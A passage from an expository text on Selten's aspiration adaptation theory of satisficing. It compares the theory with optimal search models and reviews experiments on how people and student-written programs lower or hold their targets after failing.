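This flexibility makes the theory harder to refute. If an observer can choose the retreat variable for each aspiration level after seeing what the decision maker did, any sequence of single reductions fits the theory. The theory firmly predicts which target the decision maker will lower only if the observer knows the retreat variable beforehand or the same decision maker returns to the same aspiration level several times.

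### Where Simon's and Selten's decision makers stop

Suppose the firm in the example has an aspiration level of (2, 2) and finds a plan that yields exactly that. Simon's satisficer carries out the plan, while Selten's decision maker checks whether either target can be raised and ends at (2, 3).

In Simon's account, aspiration levels rise mainly from one choice to the next, whereas Selten's decision maker raises its targets before it acts. This difference matters most after the decision maker has lowered its targets. If the firm stopped at the first feasible level on its way down from (4, 3), it would accept (2, 2) and lose a step of market share without gaining anything in return.

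With a single goal, Selten's procedure comes very close to maximizing. Suppose Simon's house seller had a scale in steps of $1,000 and could find out in advance whether any given price was achievable. He would raise his target one step at a time from $15,000 to $25,000, the highest of the three offers, and sell to the same buyer as a maximizer. With several goals, however, the procedure can end at any of several points on the frontier, and the decision maker never compares them. Selten's decision maker therefore falls short of maximizing mainly because it has several goals and no formula for combining them, whereas Simon's seller falls short even with one goal.

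Rosenfeld and Kraus describe the theory in a way closer to Simon's. Their decision maker settles the most urgent goal at a good enough value and moves on to the next without looking for better values, whereas Selten's keeps raising its targets until it is blocked. The two accounts agree if each aspiration scale ends at the value that counts as good enough. For example, if a user asks for a function that runs within two seconds, two seconds might be the top of the coding agent's scale for speed, and the agent would then have no reason to try for one second.

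### When feasibility is uncertain

In Selten's experiments, a computer correctly answered whether an aspiration level was feasible. Without one, a decision maker often has to search for a plan and judge feasibility from the results. Finding a plan that meets all the targets proves that the aspiration level is feasible, but failing to find one proves that it is infeasible only if the decision maker has tried every possible plan.

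The decision maker must judge an aspiration level infeasible before it lowers a target, and it must reach the same judgment about raising each goal's target before it can conclude that none can go up. Search alone can't prove that a level is infeasible, so at some point the decision maker must treat a run of failures as if it were proof. The theory predicts which kind of move follows this judgment, but it doesn't specify how many failures lead to it.

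A simple calculation shows how much depends on the number. Suppose that an aspiration level is feasible and that each attempt has an independent chance *p* of finding a plan that meets it. The chance of *m* failures in a row is

(1 − *p*)ᵐ.

If *p* is 0.3, a decision maker that gives up after three failures wrongly abandons a feasible level 34% of the time. This falls to 17% after five failures and 3% after ten. If *p* is only 0.05, ten failures in a row still happen 60% of the time. Ten failures are therefore weaker evidence that a level is infeasible when the problem is harder.

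Raising targets after a retreat gives the decision maker a chance to correct such mistakes. Suppose the firm starts at (2, 3), which is feasible, and gives up after three failures with *p* at 0.3. It wrongly lowers its market share target 34% of the time. If it then finds a plan for (2, 2), it tries to raise market share again and makes up to three more attempts at (2, 3), which a decision maker that stopped at (2, 2) would not make. The chance that it gives up wrongly both times is about 12%.

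People who have to act without reliable answers seem to choose the missing number themselves. Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, studied shopping programs that computer science students had written. Most of the programs set a maximum number of shops to visit. If a program reached that maximum without finding a low enough price, it bought from the cheapest shop it had seen.

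### Time and risk as goals

One way to limit the search within the theory is to set a goal for how much time or effort a decision uses. Selten's 1996 paper discusses such decision resources as goal variables. The target for each is an upper limit, so lowering the standard means allowing more time or effort.

In the worked example, the firm needed six checks to get from (4, 3) to its final level of (2, 3). Suppose it has a third target of deciding within four checks. The fourth check shows that (2, 2) is feasible, and the firm stops there because trying for more market share would take a fifth check. Simon's satisficer would have stopped at the same point, so a goal for decision resources can remove the difference between Simon's and Selten's stopping points.

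If the firm had allowed itself only three checks, it would have used them all by the time it learned that (3, 2) was infeasible. With no plan to carry out, it would have to allow itself more checks. Time would then be the retreat variable, and the firm would keep searching without changing its other targets.

With time as a goal variable, the decision maker needs only a target for time, not the money value of search costs that Simon thought people generally lack. But unlike profit and market share, time is used up by the search itself, so an aspiration level that was feasible at the beginning may be infeasible by the fifth check even if nothing else has changed. The basic procedure keeps the feasible set fixed throughout a decision, so it would have to be modified to allow for this.

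The second extension handles uncertainty with what Selten calls risk-related goal variables. In his investment experiment, participants ran a financial institution that could go bankrupt in rare but severe crises. They didn't know how many of their investments would default in a crisis, so they couldn't set a target for actual profit. They could instead set targets for profit at one or more default rates that they specified. Another goal variable was the highest default rates the institution could survive, where a higher target meant more safety.

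The numbers on Selten's slides are enough for a simplified example. The institution has 100 units of its own money and borrows at 3.5%. It puts everything into the riskier kind of investment, which pays 25%, and an investment that defaults returns nothing. If it borrows 200, it invests 300 and owes 207. It would receive 375 if nothing defaulted, so it stays solvent as long as 375(1 − *d*) ≥ 207, where *d* is the default rate. It can therefore survive a default rate of up to about 45%. If it borrows only 50, it can survive a rate of up to about 72%.

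| Amount borrowed | Profit if 14% default | Highest default rate it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15.5 | 45% |
| 50 | 9.5 | 72% |

In Selten's design, this kind of investment had an average default rate of 14% in normal periods and 61% in a crisis. An institution that aimed to survive a 70% default rate would reject the larger loan, without needing to estimate how likely a crisis was, and would then get through an average crisis.

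Selten thought this made decisions easier, since people only have to sort events into those they will take into account and those they won't. The sorting may still involve a rough judgement about probability. Somebody who prepares for a default rate of 70% but not for one of 95% presumably thinks the second is less likely, or too expensive to protect against.

### A theory for experiments to revise

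Selten regarded the theory as unfinished. In a passage from his 1998 paper that Rosenfeld and Kraus quote, he called it "a useful point of departure for theory construction" and added that modifying it to fit observed behaviour would probably take extensive experimental research. He still gave it special emphasis a year later in *What is Bounded Rationality?* (Selten 1999), his survey of the whole field.

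Some later work applies the theory more loosely. Rosenfeld and Kraus studied problems that do have a formula for the overall goal, though a difficult one, and their programs searched over variables such as price and quality, which are instruments in Selten's sense. They acknowledge both differences from Selten's theory and present their work as a generalization. Such results can support separate elements of the theory, such as ordering the goals or lowering a target after failure, but they don't test the whole procedure.

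A full test of the theory requires people to state their goals and targets while they decide. Selten said that the difficulty of creating such a situation had long delayed a convincing test. He and his colleagues eventually wrote software in which participants chose their own goal variables, set a target for each, and could change them in ways the theory forbids.

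## What experiments with people found

In Selten's experiments, participants entered their targets into a computer, so he could compare each change with what aspiration adaptation theory predicts. As predicted, they mostly changed one target at a time. There is much less evidence about which target people lower, or after how many failures.

### Three predictions and a success measure

Selten predicts that a person raises exactly one target if the aspiration level is feasible and improvable, lowers exactly one if the level is infeasible, and carries out the plan if the level is feasible but not improvable. These predictions rule out some moves that might be reasonable, such as lowering both targets at (4, 3) in the worked example.

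A prediction that allows many moves will often be right by luck. Selten corrected for this by taking the hit rate, which is how often participants made a move that the prediction allows, and subtracting the share of all possible moves that it allows. He called this share the area:

success = hit rate − area.

A prediction that allows every possible move has a hit rate of 1 and an area of 1, so its success is 0. Someone who picks moves at random also scores about 0 on average. Selten examined the measure's properties in a 1991 article.

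If each target can go up, go down or stay the same, two goals give nine possible combinations. Two of these raise one target and leave the other alone, so the area is 22%. With three goals, 3 of the 27 combinations raise one target and leave the others alone, so the area is 11%. Only one combination changes nothing, so the area for carrying out the plan is 11% with two goals and 4% with three. Selten's averages, 13.1% for raising one target and 6.2% for carrying out the plan, fall within these ranges, so he probably counted in much the same way.

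### The financial-institution experiment

In this experiment, 136 economics students in Berlin and Kiel each ran the financial institution described earlier for up to 60 periods, or until it became insolvent. Participants earned money in proportion to their total profit, but only a quarter of that profit counted if they became insolvent.

Half of the students set targets. Besides the risk-related goal variables described earlier, they could choose others, such as the ratio of debt to equity, or combine some of them into new ones with formulas. In 91% of cases, they ended a period with more than one goal variable. At some point, 21 of the 68 students aimed for profit together with the highest default rates they could survive in both kinds of investment, and they kept that combination for about half of their periods on average.

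Selten calculated the hit rate and the area for each participant and then averaged them:

| Current aspiration level | Predicted move | Hit rate | Area | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible and improvable | raise exactly one target | 0.80 | 0.131 | 0.669 |
| Infeasible | lower exactly one target | 0.774 | 0.131 | 0.643 |
| Feasible, not improvable | carry out the plan | 0.859 | 0.062 | 0.797 |

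These are high scores compared with other experimental studies, according to Selten. Participants still broke the predictions in 14% to 23% of cases.

Solvent participants followed the predictions more closely than insolvent ones (one-sided p = 0.007). Closer agreement was weakly correlated with a higher payoff (rank correlation 0.24, one-sided p = 0.03). Selten took these results as a sign that the theory is partly good advice as well as a description. But the results don't show that following the theory makes people successful. A careful person might both use the software methodically and borrow less, and solvent participants had more practice because they played more periods.

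The other 68 students, the controls, filled in the institution's balance sheet directly. They set no targets, so Selten couldn't test the three predictions on them. Setting targets didn't prevent insolvency. Of the students who set them, 51% became insolvent, compared with 44% of the controls, and the difference isn't statistically significant.

Setting targets did affect how much risk people took. To measure this, Selten calculated the result each participant could expect if a crisis came in a given period. Before their first crisis, the controls tended to take more risk as time went on, while the students who set targets took about the same risk throughout (one-sided p = 0.004 for the difference in trends). He thought the controls felt safer because nothing had happened, although they had learned nothing about crises, and that having to set a target made the other students notice this.

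Among participants who stayed solvent, those who set targets averaged 347.6 on the total that determined their payoff, compared with 258.2 for the controls (one-sided p = 0.014). This comparison leaves out the nearly half of students who became insolvent. Their exclusion isn't random, because large risks raise profits in normal periods but also cause insolvency. With all students included, the averages are much closer, at 188.6 and 167.8, and Selten noted that standard statistical tests don't apply to this difference.

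### The monopoly experiment

Selten and colleagues had 63 participants each run a simulated monopoly for 50 periods. Participants knew in which direction the firm's variables affected one another and where there were delays, but had no numbers for these effects. They could choose goal variables such as profit, product quality, brand awareness and unit cost, and 92% of the sets they settled on contained more than one goal.

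Participants changed their aspiration levels "in strong agreement" with the theory's basic principles. Those who kept the same goal variables for longer earned more, and so did those whose goals more often covered the causes of long-run profit. In this market, that meant controlling quality and brand awareness as well as current profit. The most successful participant controlled all three in every period and earned more than 94% of the highest possible profit. Selten calculated that maximum with dynamic programming, which finds the best sequence of decisions but requires the exact formulas, which the participants didn't have.

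In *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation*, Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch (2008) report that many participants reached a nearly stationary situation, where their aspiration level barely changed for several periods. These participants tended to earn more than the others, but some of them then deviated from the theory to look for a more profitable stationary situation.

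In the worked example, a similar deviation would take the firm from (3, 1) to (2, 3). A firm with many periods left has good reason to try this, because it can often go back if the new point is worse and gains in every remaining period if the new point is better. The theory may therefore better describe how people reach a satisfactory point than what they do once they have been there for a while.

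### Programs that students wrote

The students who wrote programs for Rosenfeld and Kraus had no software to check their targets, and their grade depended on how well the programs performed. Three judges, two of whom did not co-write the study, then classified each program's strategy.

In one task, 41 programs shopped for a television. Prices averaged 1,000 and varied from store to store, and each visit cost 15. By the judges' average count, about 30 programs combined a price limit with a maximum number of stores, the strategy described earlier. About six programs used only a price limit, and five only a number of stores. (The optimal program buys at any price below 789 and never changes this limit.)

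Following different instructions, 27 of the 41 students wrote programs that copied how they themselves would shop, and 14 tried to get the lowest total cost. The two groups' average costs were similar, at 835 and 828. Rosenfeld and Kraus concluded that even people who try to write an optimal program mostly reproduce their own habits.

This is fairly good evidence that people plan to lower a standard after a fixed number of failures, but weaker evidence for Selten's procedure, in which a target falls one step at a time. A program that couldn't find a television for 800 kept that limit until the last store and then accepted the best available price, rather than raising the limit to 810 and then 820.

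In the other task, 57 programs set the price and quality of a monopolist's product over 50 periods. Rosenfeld and Kraus counted about 44 of them as fitting the theory:

| How the program set price and quality | Average count | Counted as fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for one, used a fixed rule for the other | 21.7 | yes |
| Searched for one, then for the other | 17.0 | yes |
| Alternated, going back to lower an earlier value | 5.0 | yes |
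| Searched for both at once | 10.0 | no |
| Used fixed rules for both | 3.3 | no |

The figure of 44 overstates the support for the theory. About 22 of these programs searched for only one variable, so they couldn't violate the theory by adjusting two in the same search. Rosenfeld and Kraus call this case "trivial". Another 17 searched for both variables in turn but never went back to the one they had settled first. Only about 5 of the 57 returned to an earlier value and lowered it.

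Rosenfeld and Kraus suggest that students rarely used retreat here because they saw no conflict between price and quality. If so, the 17 programs don't contradict the theory, since it predicts retreat only when an aspiration level is infeasible. But the programs provide no evidence about retreat either.

The judges also disagreed about what counts as a search. One judge found 9 programs that searched for price and then quality, while another found 23. Their totals for programs that fit the theory were closer, ranging from 41 to 45.

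### What sellers revised

A person whose target is out of reach can also look for a better plan or become more optimistic. Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues (2009), in *Satisficing in sales competition*, examined which of these people choose. They had 128 students at the University of Jena act as sellers in markets with two sellers each. In every period, each seller chose a quantity to sell, predicted the rival's quantity, and stated a satisfactory profit for each of three levels of demand. The profit was

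(demand − own quantity − rival's quantity) × own quantity.

Suppose demand is 24, and a seller plans to sell 6 and expects the rival to sell 8. The expected profit is (24 − 6 − 8) × 6 = 60, short of a target of 64. The seller could sell 8 instead, for a profit of 64. The seller could also keep the plan to sell 6 but predict that the rival will sell only 7, which raises the expected profit to 66. Or the seller could lower the target to 60.

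For the first 12 periods, the software made sellers revise their profit target, their own quantity or their predictions until their expected profit met the target at every level of demand. In 1,044 cases the first attempt failed this check. Sellers changed their targets in 66% of the revisions, and their quantities and predictions in about 17% each. In Simon's terms these sellers weren't very persistent, because they lowered their standard far more often than they tried a new option. The published version, *Satisficing search versus aspiration adaptation in sales competition* (2011), describes this as consistent with aspiration adaptation theory.

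Berninghaus and colleagues think sellers may have lowered their targets because it was the easiest change. Lowering a target requires no calculation, whereas finding a better quantity means thinking through the market again. They say they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. They also note that sellers had no reason to change their predictions within a period, because they received no new information during it.

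In the next 12 periods, sellers could ignore the check. They revised only 150 of the 1,368 cases that failed it, again mostly by changing the target (62%). More than 60% of sellers still finished each period with targets they expected to meet. But sellers were clearly less likely to lower an unreachable target when they could also leave it unchanged.

The experiment also contains evidence against Selten's theory. The theory predicts that sellers will raise targets that are below the profit they expect, but most sellers left theirs below it. Among participants who met all their targets, 94% had set at least one target below the profit they expected, and 70% had set all three below it.

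The payment rule may be part of the reason. When sellers' earnings depended on their targets, they received the target amount only if their actual profit reached it, so a cautious target was safer. However, Berninghaus and colleagues cite a related experiment where this motive mattered less and the result was similar. The software may also have contributed, because it told sellers whether they had met their targets but, unlike Selten's software, did not tell them they could raise those targets. Without that prompt, people may stop at the first feasible level, like Simon's satisficer.

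### Stopping thresholds in a single search

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin studied how people decide to stop searching. Students at New York University chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money. Each amount was written out in words as three or seven additions and subtractions, so working out its value took effort.

In the main experiment, with 76 students, the researchers counted only the option a student had selected at a random moment within two minutes. This gave students a reason to select the best option they had found so far and switch when they found a better one. The researchers could then see which options each student had judged not good enough to stop at.

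Most students stopped when they had found an option above a certain value. The estimated threshold was $9.54 for lists of 10 simple sums and $15.54 for lists of 40. With longer sums, the thresholds fell to $6.36 and $10.84. Simon expected standards to be lower when satisfactory options are harder to find, and the effect of longer sums fits this. A fixed threshold for each kind of list correctly described about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue for simple sums and 78% for longer ones, compared with 50% by chance.

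A fixed time limit, which Caplin and colleagues also considered, doesn't fit how long their students searched. Those who found a high value at once stopped early, and those who switched most often searched the longest. The students who wrote shopping programs, by contrast, mostly limited the length of the search.

The threshold didn't seem to fall during a search, even though a falling threshold would have been optimal in this experiment because the longer a student searched, the less likely a new find was to affect the payment. Caplin and colleagues tested for a fall by looking for contradictions. If a student stops at $8 in one search but continues past $10 in another, that contradicts a fixed threshold. It also contradicts a falling threshold, but only if the student stopped at $8 earlier in the first search than they passed over $10 in the second. The data contradicted a fixed threshold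 in 24% of the relevant observations and a falling threshold in 32%.

van Baal's shoppers, on the other hand, did adjust their limits within a single search. They may have been learning about prices from each shop, whereas the students knew the distribution of values from the start, so a run of poor options told them little about the remaining ones. The students also couldn't fail outright, because they could always keep the best option they had found. If this explains the difference, people lower a standard mainly when their failures give them new information about what is achievable.

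### Can adjustable aspirations fit any behaviour?

Critics could object that a theory with movable aspiration levels explains everything and therefore predicts nothing. For example, it could explain why Simon's house seller accepts $14,000 by assuming his aspiration level has fallen, or why he refuses $16,000 by assuming it has risen.

Caplin and colleagues point out that final choices alone can't refute even satisficing with a fixed threshold unless people always search in the same order. Someone who chose the worse of two satisfactory options may have come across it first. Their experiment therefore recorded people's provisional choices during the search.

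The objection doesn't work against Selten's three predictions. His participants stated their targets before the computer told them whether those targets were feasible, so he couldn't choose the targets afterwards to fit what the participants did. The predictions failed in roughly one case in five for the financial institution. The monopoly participants who left a stationary point to look for a better one also acted against the theory.

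However, the predictions don't specify which target changes. If the observer knew the retreat variable in advance, the prediction for an infeasible aspiration level with three goals would allow only one of the 27 combinations instead of three. Selten's figures don't show how well the theory would do on this much stricter test.

Part of the theory's success score also comes from ruling out moves that hardly anybody would make, such as raising every target when the current ones are already infeasible. Suppose a person with three goals chooses at random among the seven ways of lowering one or more targets without raising any. Three of the seven lower exactly one target, so the prediction would be right 43% of the time, or 67% with two goals. Selten's hit rate of 77% is higher than both figures, but by much less than the success score of 0.643 suggests.

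### Did the software encourage single changes?

When the computer showed that an aspiration level could be improved, Selten's participants could also pick one goal variable and request the best value it could reach. Knowing that value makes it natural to raise the target for that variable and leave the others unchanged.

The feasibility answers may have had a similar effect. If a participant lowers two targets and the new level is feasible, they can't tell whether one reduction would have been enough. Changing one target at a time avoids this problem, so participants may have done it because it is a good way to get information from a computer, whether or not they do so elsewhere.

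In *Designing for deliberative goal-based decision making in environments with rare adverse events*, Hohnisch, Pittnauer and colleagues (2016) used a later version of the financial-institution experiment, with three fixed goal variables. The researchers told participants that they could change more than one target after an infeasible result, and that raising one target would usually leave less room to raise the others. Participants could move to the next period only from a feasible level that couldn't be improved. If the software in Selten's earlier experiment had the same restriction, nobody could have stopped at the first feasible level, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would have preferred to stop there.

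In Selten's defence, participants could still change several targets at once. The control group can't settle this because it had neither targets nor feasibility answers. A better test would have all participants set targets but give feasibility answers to only half.

The student programs ran without a feasibility tool, so they provide a rough check on whether the software in Selten's experiment created the habit of changing one thing at a time. About 32 of the 57 monopoly programs searched for both price and quality. Of these, about 22 (69%) adjusted one at a time, and 10 adjusted both together. The 69% is not far below the hit rates of 77% and 80% in Selten's experiment. The comparison is loose, because price and quality are instruments rather than goals, and because it counts programs, whereas Selten counted moves. Still, it suggests that the software didn't create the habit, although it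 may have strengthened it.

Because the computer answered immediately, Selten's experiments also can't show how many failures people need before they treat a target as unreachable. The shopping programs provide some evidence, but the students set the limits in them before the search began.

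## When an optimizer would also lower its standard

An optimizer can also lower its standard after repeated failure, so doing this doesn't prove that a decision maker is satisficing. An optimizer chooses whatever gives the best result on average, so it accepts an offer that is at least as good as what it can expect from searching further. Its standard therefore falls whenever the prospects of further search get worse. If those prospects stay the same, the standard should too, however many attempts have failed.

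### Why the limit stays at 789

In the television-shopping task that Rosenfeld and Kraus gave their students, the standard should stay constant at the optimal price limit of 789. Prices follow a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, each store visit costs 15, and the shopper can return to any earlier store.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose the lowest price so far is *x*. If the next store charges a price *p* below *x*, the visit saves *x* − *p*. Otherwise it saves nothing. The shopper should go on as long as the average saving is more than 15, so the limit is the value of *x* that satisfies

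E[max(*x* − *p*, 0)] = 15.

When the lowest price found is 789, about 14.6% of stores are cheaper, by 103 on average, so another visit would save an average of about 15 (0.146 × 103). At a lowest price of 850, another visit would save 26 on average, so the shopper should continue. At 750, it would save only 10.

The number of stores already visited doesn't appear in this calculation. The shopper has paid for those visits whether or not they continue, and they know the distribution of prices from the start, so a run of expensive stores doesn't change what they should expect from the next one. About 21% of shoppers who follow this strategy will find nothing below 789 in their first ten stores, and their limit should still be 789. Planning several visits ahead doesn't change the limit either. The lowest price so far can only go down, so later visits save less on average than the next one. If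 the next visit isn't expected to save at least 15, the later ones aren't either.

The limit stays the same when the number of stores is limited, because the shopper can always return to an earlier store. After the last store, the shopper buys at the lowest price seen, even if it is 850. The limit only determines when to stop before the stores run out, so this purchase doesn't reflect a lowered standard, though an observer could mistake it for one.

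### When the best options come first

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, described the constant limit as already well known and extended the problem to options that differ. In his model, each option is a closed box with its own opening cost and its own distribution of rewards, and the searcher can keep only one reward. Each box has a reservation price, the certain reward that the searcher would value equally with the chance to open the box. The best strategy is to open the boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation price of every unopened box.

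Under this strategy the acceptable reward falls as the search goes on, because the searcher opens the most promising boxes first. Suppose a box contains a reward *R* with probability *p* and is otherwise empty, and costs *c* to open. Its reservation price is

*R* − *c*/*p*.

With a reward of 10 and a cost of 1 to open each box, boxes with success probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have reservation prices of 8, 6 and 2. Suppose a compromise worth 5 is always available. The optimizer opens the first box and, if it is empty, the second. If that is empty too, it takes the compromise it has already declined twice, even though its beliefs about the third box haven't changed. A programmer with three ideas for a repair who tries the best ones first could reasonably do the same.

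In Weitzman's main example, a research department can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. The alpha project costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The omega project costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the department should develop omega first, because a success with omega would make alpha unnecessary. The whole programme then has an expected value of 56.3, against 55.9 if it starts with alpha.

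When omega fails, as it does four times out of five, the department develops alpha and accepts whatever it delivers. The department planned this from the beginning, even though it seems to have lowered its aspirations from 240 to 100 or even 55.

Weitzman's model leaves out deadlines, lost offers, and learning about the remaining options from the ones already tried. Adding these can make an optimizer's standard fall even when all the options are alike.

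### A deadline with no way back

Suppose that offers are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, that a rejected offer can't be accepted later, and that search is free but ends after a fixed number of offers. The optimizer accepts an offer if it is at least as good as the expected result of rejecting it.

If only one more offer is to come, the optimizer will have to take it, and it will be worth 0.5 on average. The threshold for the current offer is therefore 0.5. If two more are to come, the optimizer will accept the first of them if it is above 0.5. This happens half the time, and such offers average 0.75. Otherwise it goes on to the last offer, worth 0.5 on average. The threshold is then

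0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625.

By the same reasoning, if *v* is the threshold with *n* offers still to come, the threshold with *n* + 1 to come is (1 + *v*²)/2. With three to come, it is (1 + 0.625²)/2, or about 0.695. So as offers fail to meet its standard, the optimizer lowers it from 0.695 to 0.625 to 0.5, and then accepts any last offer.

Simon worked out this kind of rule in the appendix to his 1955 article. In his example, a person selling a house sets an acceptance price each day and sells to the highest bidder above it. The best acceptance price on any day equals the sale price the seller can expect from waiting and setting the later prices optimally. Simon assumed a last day on which the acceptance price is low enough to guarantee a sale, so the seller can work backwards to find the earlier prices. If one offer arrives each week and is equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000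 and $20,000, the seller should want about $16,950 with three more offers to come, $16,250 with two, and $15,000 with one.

Someone who saw only these prices could mistake the optimizer for Simon's other seller, who starts high and lowers the price by feel. Unlike that seller, the optimizer needs virtually complete information about the probabilities of all future offers, and Simon doubted that sellers usually have it.

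The deadline lowers the threshold only because the seller can't go back to earlier buyers. If all offers stayed open and waiting were free, the seller should wait for every offer and take the best. A coding agent can often restore an earlier version of its code, so a step limit doesn't by itself justify lowering its standard as the limit approaches.

### Learning that a target may be impossible

Failure can also be evidence that a requirement is unachievable. Suppose a requirement is achievable with probability 0.8. If it is, each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.3. If it isn't, every attempt fails.

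Out of 1,000 such tasks, 800 are achievable and 200 are not. Each round of attempts solves 30% of the achievable tasks that remain. After three rounds, about 274 of them are still unsolved, together with all 200 impossible ones. The probability that a task with three failures is achievable is therefore 274/474, or 0.58. After *n* failures it is

0.8 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.2).

Multiplying this by 0.3 gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

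| Failures so far | Probability that the requirement is achievable | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.174 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.121 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.096 |

If an attempt uses resources worth a tenth of the value of success, it is worth making only while its chance of success is above 0.1. The optimizer therefore makes a sixth attempt after five failures and gives up if that fails too. Its chance won't improve later, because each further failure lowers the next attempt's chance of success.

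The optimizer gives up once it judges that another attempt isn't worth the effort, even though there is still about one chance in three that the requirement is achievable. Selten's decision maker has to treat an aspiration level as infeasible before lowering a target.

A simple stopping rule can still be optimal when the searcher is learning. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation prices still describe the best strategy for a large class of learning rules. But Radner (1975), in a lecture also called *Satisficing*, pointed out that in some fairly simple search problems no aspiration level, even one that changes with the history of offers, describes the best strategy.

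For example, suppose every shop in a town normally charges 900, but during a sale half of them charge 750 and the other half 500. Each visit costs 15. A shopper who sees a price of 900 knows there is no sale, so they should buy. A shopper who sees 750 knows the next shop has an even chance of charging 500, so another visit saves 125 on average. An optimizing shopper therefore accepts 900 but turns down 750, even though they want the lowest price.

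### Do people hold a constant threshold?

Researchers can set up a laboratory search in which the best threshold should stay constant, then ask participants for their own thresholds. Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2009), in *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, did this with 38 New York University undergraduates in each of three versions of a job search. Offers arrived at random intervals from a distribution that the students had seen beforehand. Students couldn't return to earlier offers and had no deadline, so what they could expect from continuing to search never changed. Before seeing each offer, a student stated a minimum acceptable amount, and the computer accepted the offer if it was higher, which gave students a reason to state their true threshold.

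In the main version, where waiting also cost money, students' first stated thresholds averaged 102% of the optimal level. After that, thresholds fell in 64% of the steps from one offer to the next, stayed the same in 21% and rose in 15%. In searches that ended with the fourth offer, the average threshold fell from 15.89 experimental dollars to 14.33, 12.64 and finally 9.79. These searches were all the same length, so the fall isn't merely due to choosier students searching for longer.

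The students' thresholds fell by an average of 2.24 within a search and rose by an average of 1.92 before the next, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This almost complete recovery counts against the explanation that the students were learning. Those who received poor offers may have concluded that the distribution was worse than they had thought, which would make a lower threshold sensible. But they should then have started the next search in the same environment with a lower threshold.

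The other two versions separated waiting from spending. When students waited but paid nothing, their thresholds fell by one experimental dollar about every six seconds. When offers arrived immediately but cost money, thresholds fell less than half as steeply and did not change in 59% of the steps. Brown and colleagues concluded that the uncertain wait was the main cause of the decline.

A further version of the experiment, with 36 students, tested whether thresholds fell because payoffs visibly shrank the longer a search lasted. In this version payoffs didn't shrink, but the search could end at any moment and leave the student with nothing. This is theoretically the same problem, and thresholds fell at almost the same rate.

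If waiting becomes more unpleasant the longer it lasts, the prospects of carrying on get worse, and a falling threshold is optimal again. Brown and colleagues present a modified model with this assumption, but they inferred the growing discomfort from the thresholds it is supposed to explain. If researchers can add hidden costs to an optimizing model afterwards, it is as hard to refute as an aspiration level that they can move at will. Growing discomfort also doesn't explain why thresholds fell when students paid but didn't wait. In that version, each additional dollar of accumulated cost lowered the threshold by about 1.78 dollars, although money already spent should make no difference to an optimizer.

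*Social comparisons in job search* (Fu, Sefton and Upward, 2017), a later laboratory study, also found that thresholds fell, and at similar rates whether people searched alone or received feedback about a partner's search. By contrast, the students in the experiment by Caplin and colleagues kept a fairly constant threshold when a falling one would have been optimal. So people's thresholds can depart from the optimal path in either direction, although according to Artinger and colleagues, people who can learn from experience come close to optimal stopping rules.

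Outside the laboratory, unemployed people have several good reasons to lower the wage they would accept, such as benefits that will run out. Davis and Krolikowski, in *Reservation Wages Revisited*, found that these wages fell by about 0.3% a week in their survey, compared with about 0.1% in an earlier survey in New Jersey, where benefits could last up to 99 weeks. A standard optimizing model predicts this difference, because acceptable wages should fall faster when benefits run out sooner. But Krueger and Mueller (2014), in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Reservation Wages*, found that although acceptable wages fell, they started higher and fell more slowly than an optimizing model predicts. They suggested that many workers misjudge their prospects or base their demands on their previous wage.

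### Telling an optimizer from an aspiration adapter

A better test is to change what search costs, what success is worth, or how likely it is, and see whether the point of giving up moves. In the learning example, it should move a long way:

| Change to the example | Optimizer gives up after failure number |
|---|---|
| No change | 6 |
| Each attempt costs half as much | 9 |
| The requirement is achievable with probability 0.95 | 11 |
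| A compromise worth half as much as success is available | 2 |

In the last case, success adds only half as much value as before, so an attempt is worth making only if its probability of success is above 0.2. After two failures, that probability is just below 0.2. A decision maker that always lowers its standard after six failures matches the optimizer only in the first row.

Failures that contain no information, like the eight identical errors in the Django run, are another way to tell an optimizer from an agent that follows a rule based on counting error messages. Such failures should not make the optimizer more willing to drop a requirement, but they would move the other agent closer to dropping it.

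Several goals give more opportunities to tell the two apart. In the earlier worked example, the firm's final choice was between (2, 3) and (3, 1), where the first number is the profit target and the second is the market share target. An optimizer needs a formula for weighing profit against market share. Suppose a step of profit is worth 3 and a step of market share is worth 1. Then (2, 3) is worth 9 and (3, 1) is worth 10, so the optimizer chooses (3, 1). If the value of a step of market share rises to 2, (2, 3) is worth 12 and (3, 1) is worth 11, so it chooses (2, 3).

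When Selten's firm starts from (3, 3), the retreat variable determines which of the two it ends up with, even if that is the less valuable one. An optimizer makes whichever concession loses the least value while still getting it to an achievable result, and it switches to lowering another goal when that would lose less. A single concession isn't enough to tell the firm from an optimizer, because the retreat variable may also be the goal that loses the least value when lowered.

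The optimizer can also make several concessions at once. If it knows which levels are feasible, it moves directly from (4, 3) to (3, 1), although Selten's procedure forbids lowering both targets in one step. If market share becomes more valuable when the firm is already at (3, 1), the optimizer moves to (2, 3), but Selten's firm stays at (3, 1).

Small steps are weaker evidence against optimization than large jumps are against Selten's theory, because an optimizer that doesn't know which levels are feasible may also lower its standard one step at a time. It can learn from each attempt whether a small reduction is enough. Its steps should get larger when attempts take more time or compute, since it can make fewer of them.

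A response to changed conditions isn't conclusive either. Artinger and colleagues describe a study of used-car dealers, nearly all of whom set a high initial price, kept it for a fixed time, and then lowered it, usually by a predetermined amount. This simple rule predicted the path of individual prices, including cases where one of two nearly identical cars at the same dealer was cheaper only because it had been there longer. But dealers in densely populated areas with more competition waited less before cutting the price. A dealer who adjusts a simple rule to the local market can therefore look like an optimizer in a comparison between markets. A change in the middle of a search is more revealing, because a fixed schedule stays the same until somebody revises it.

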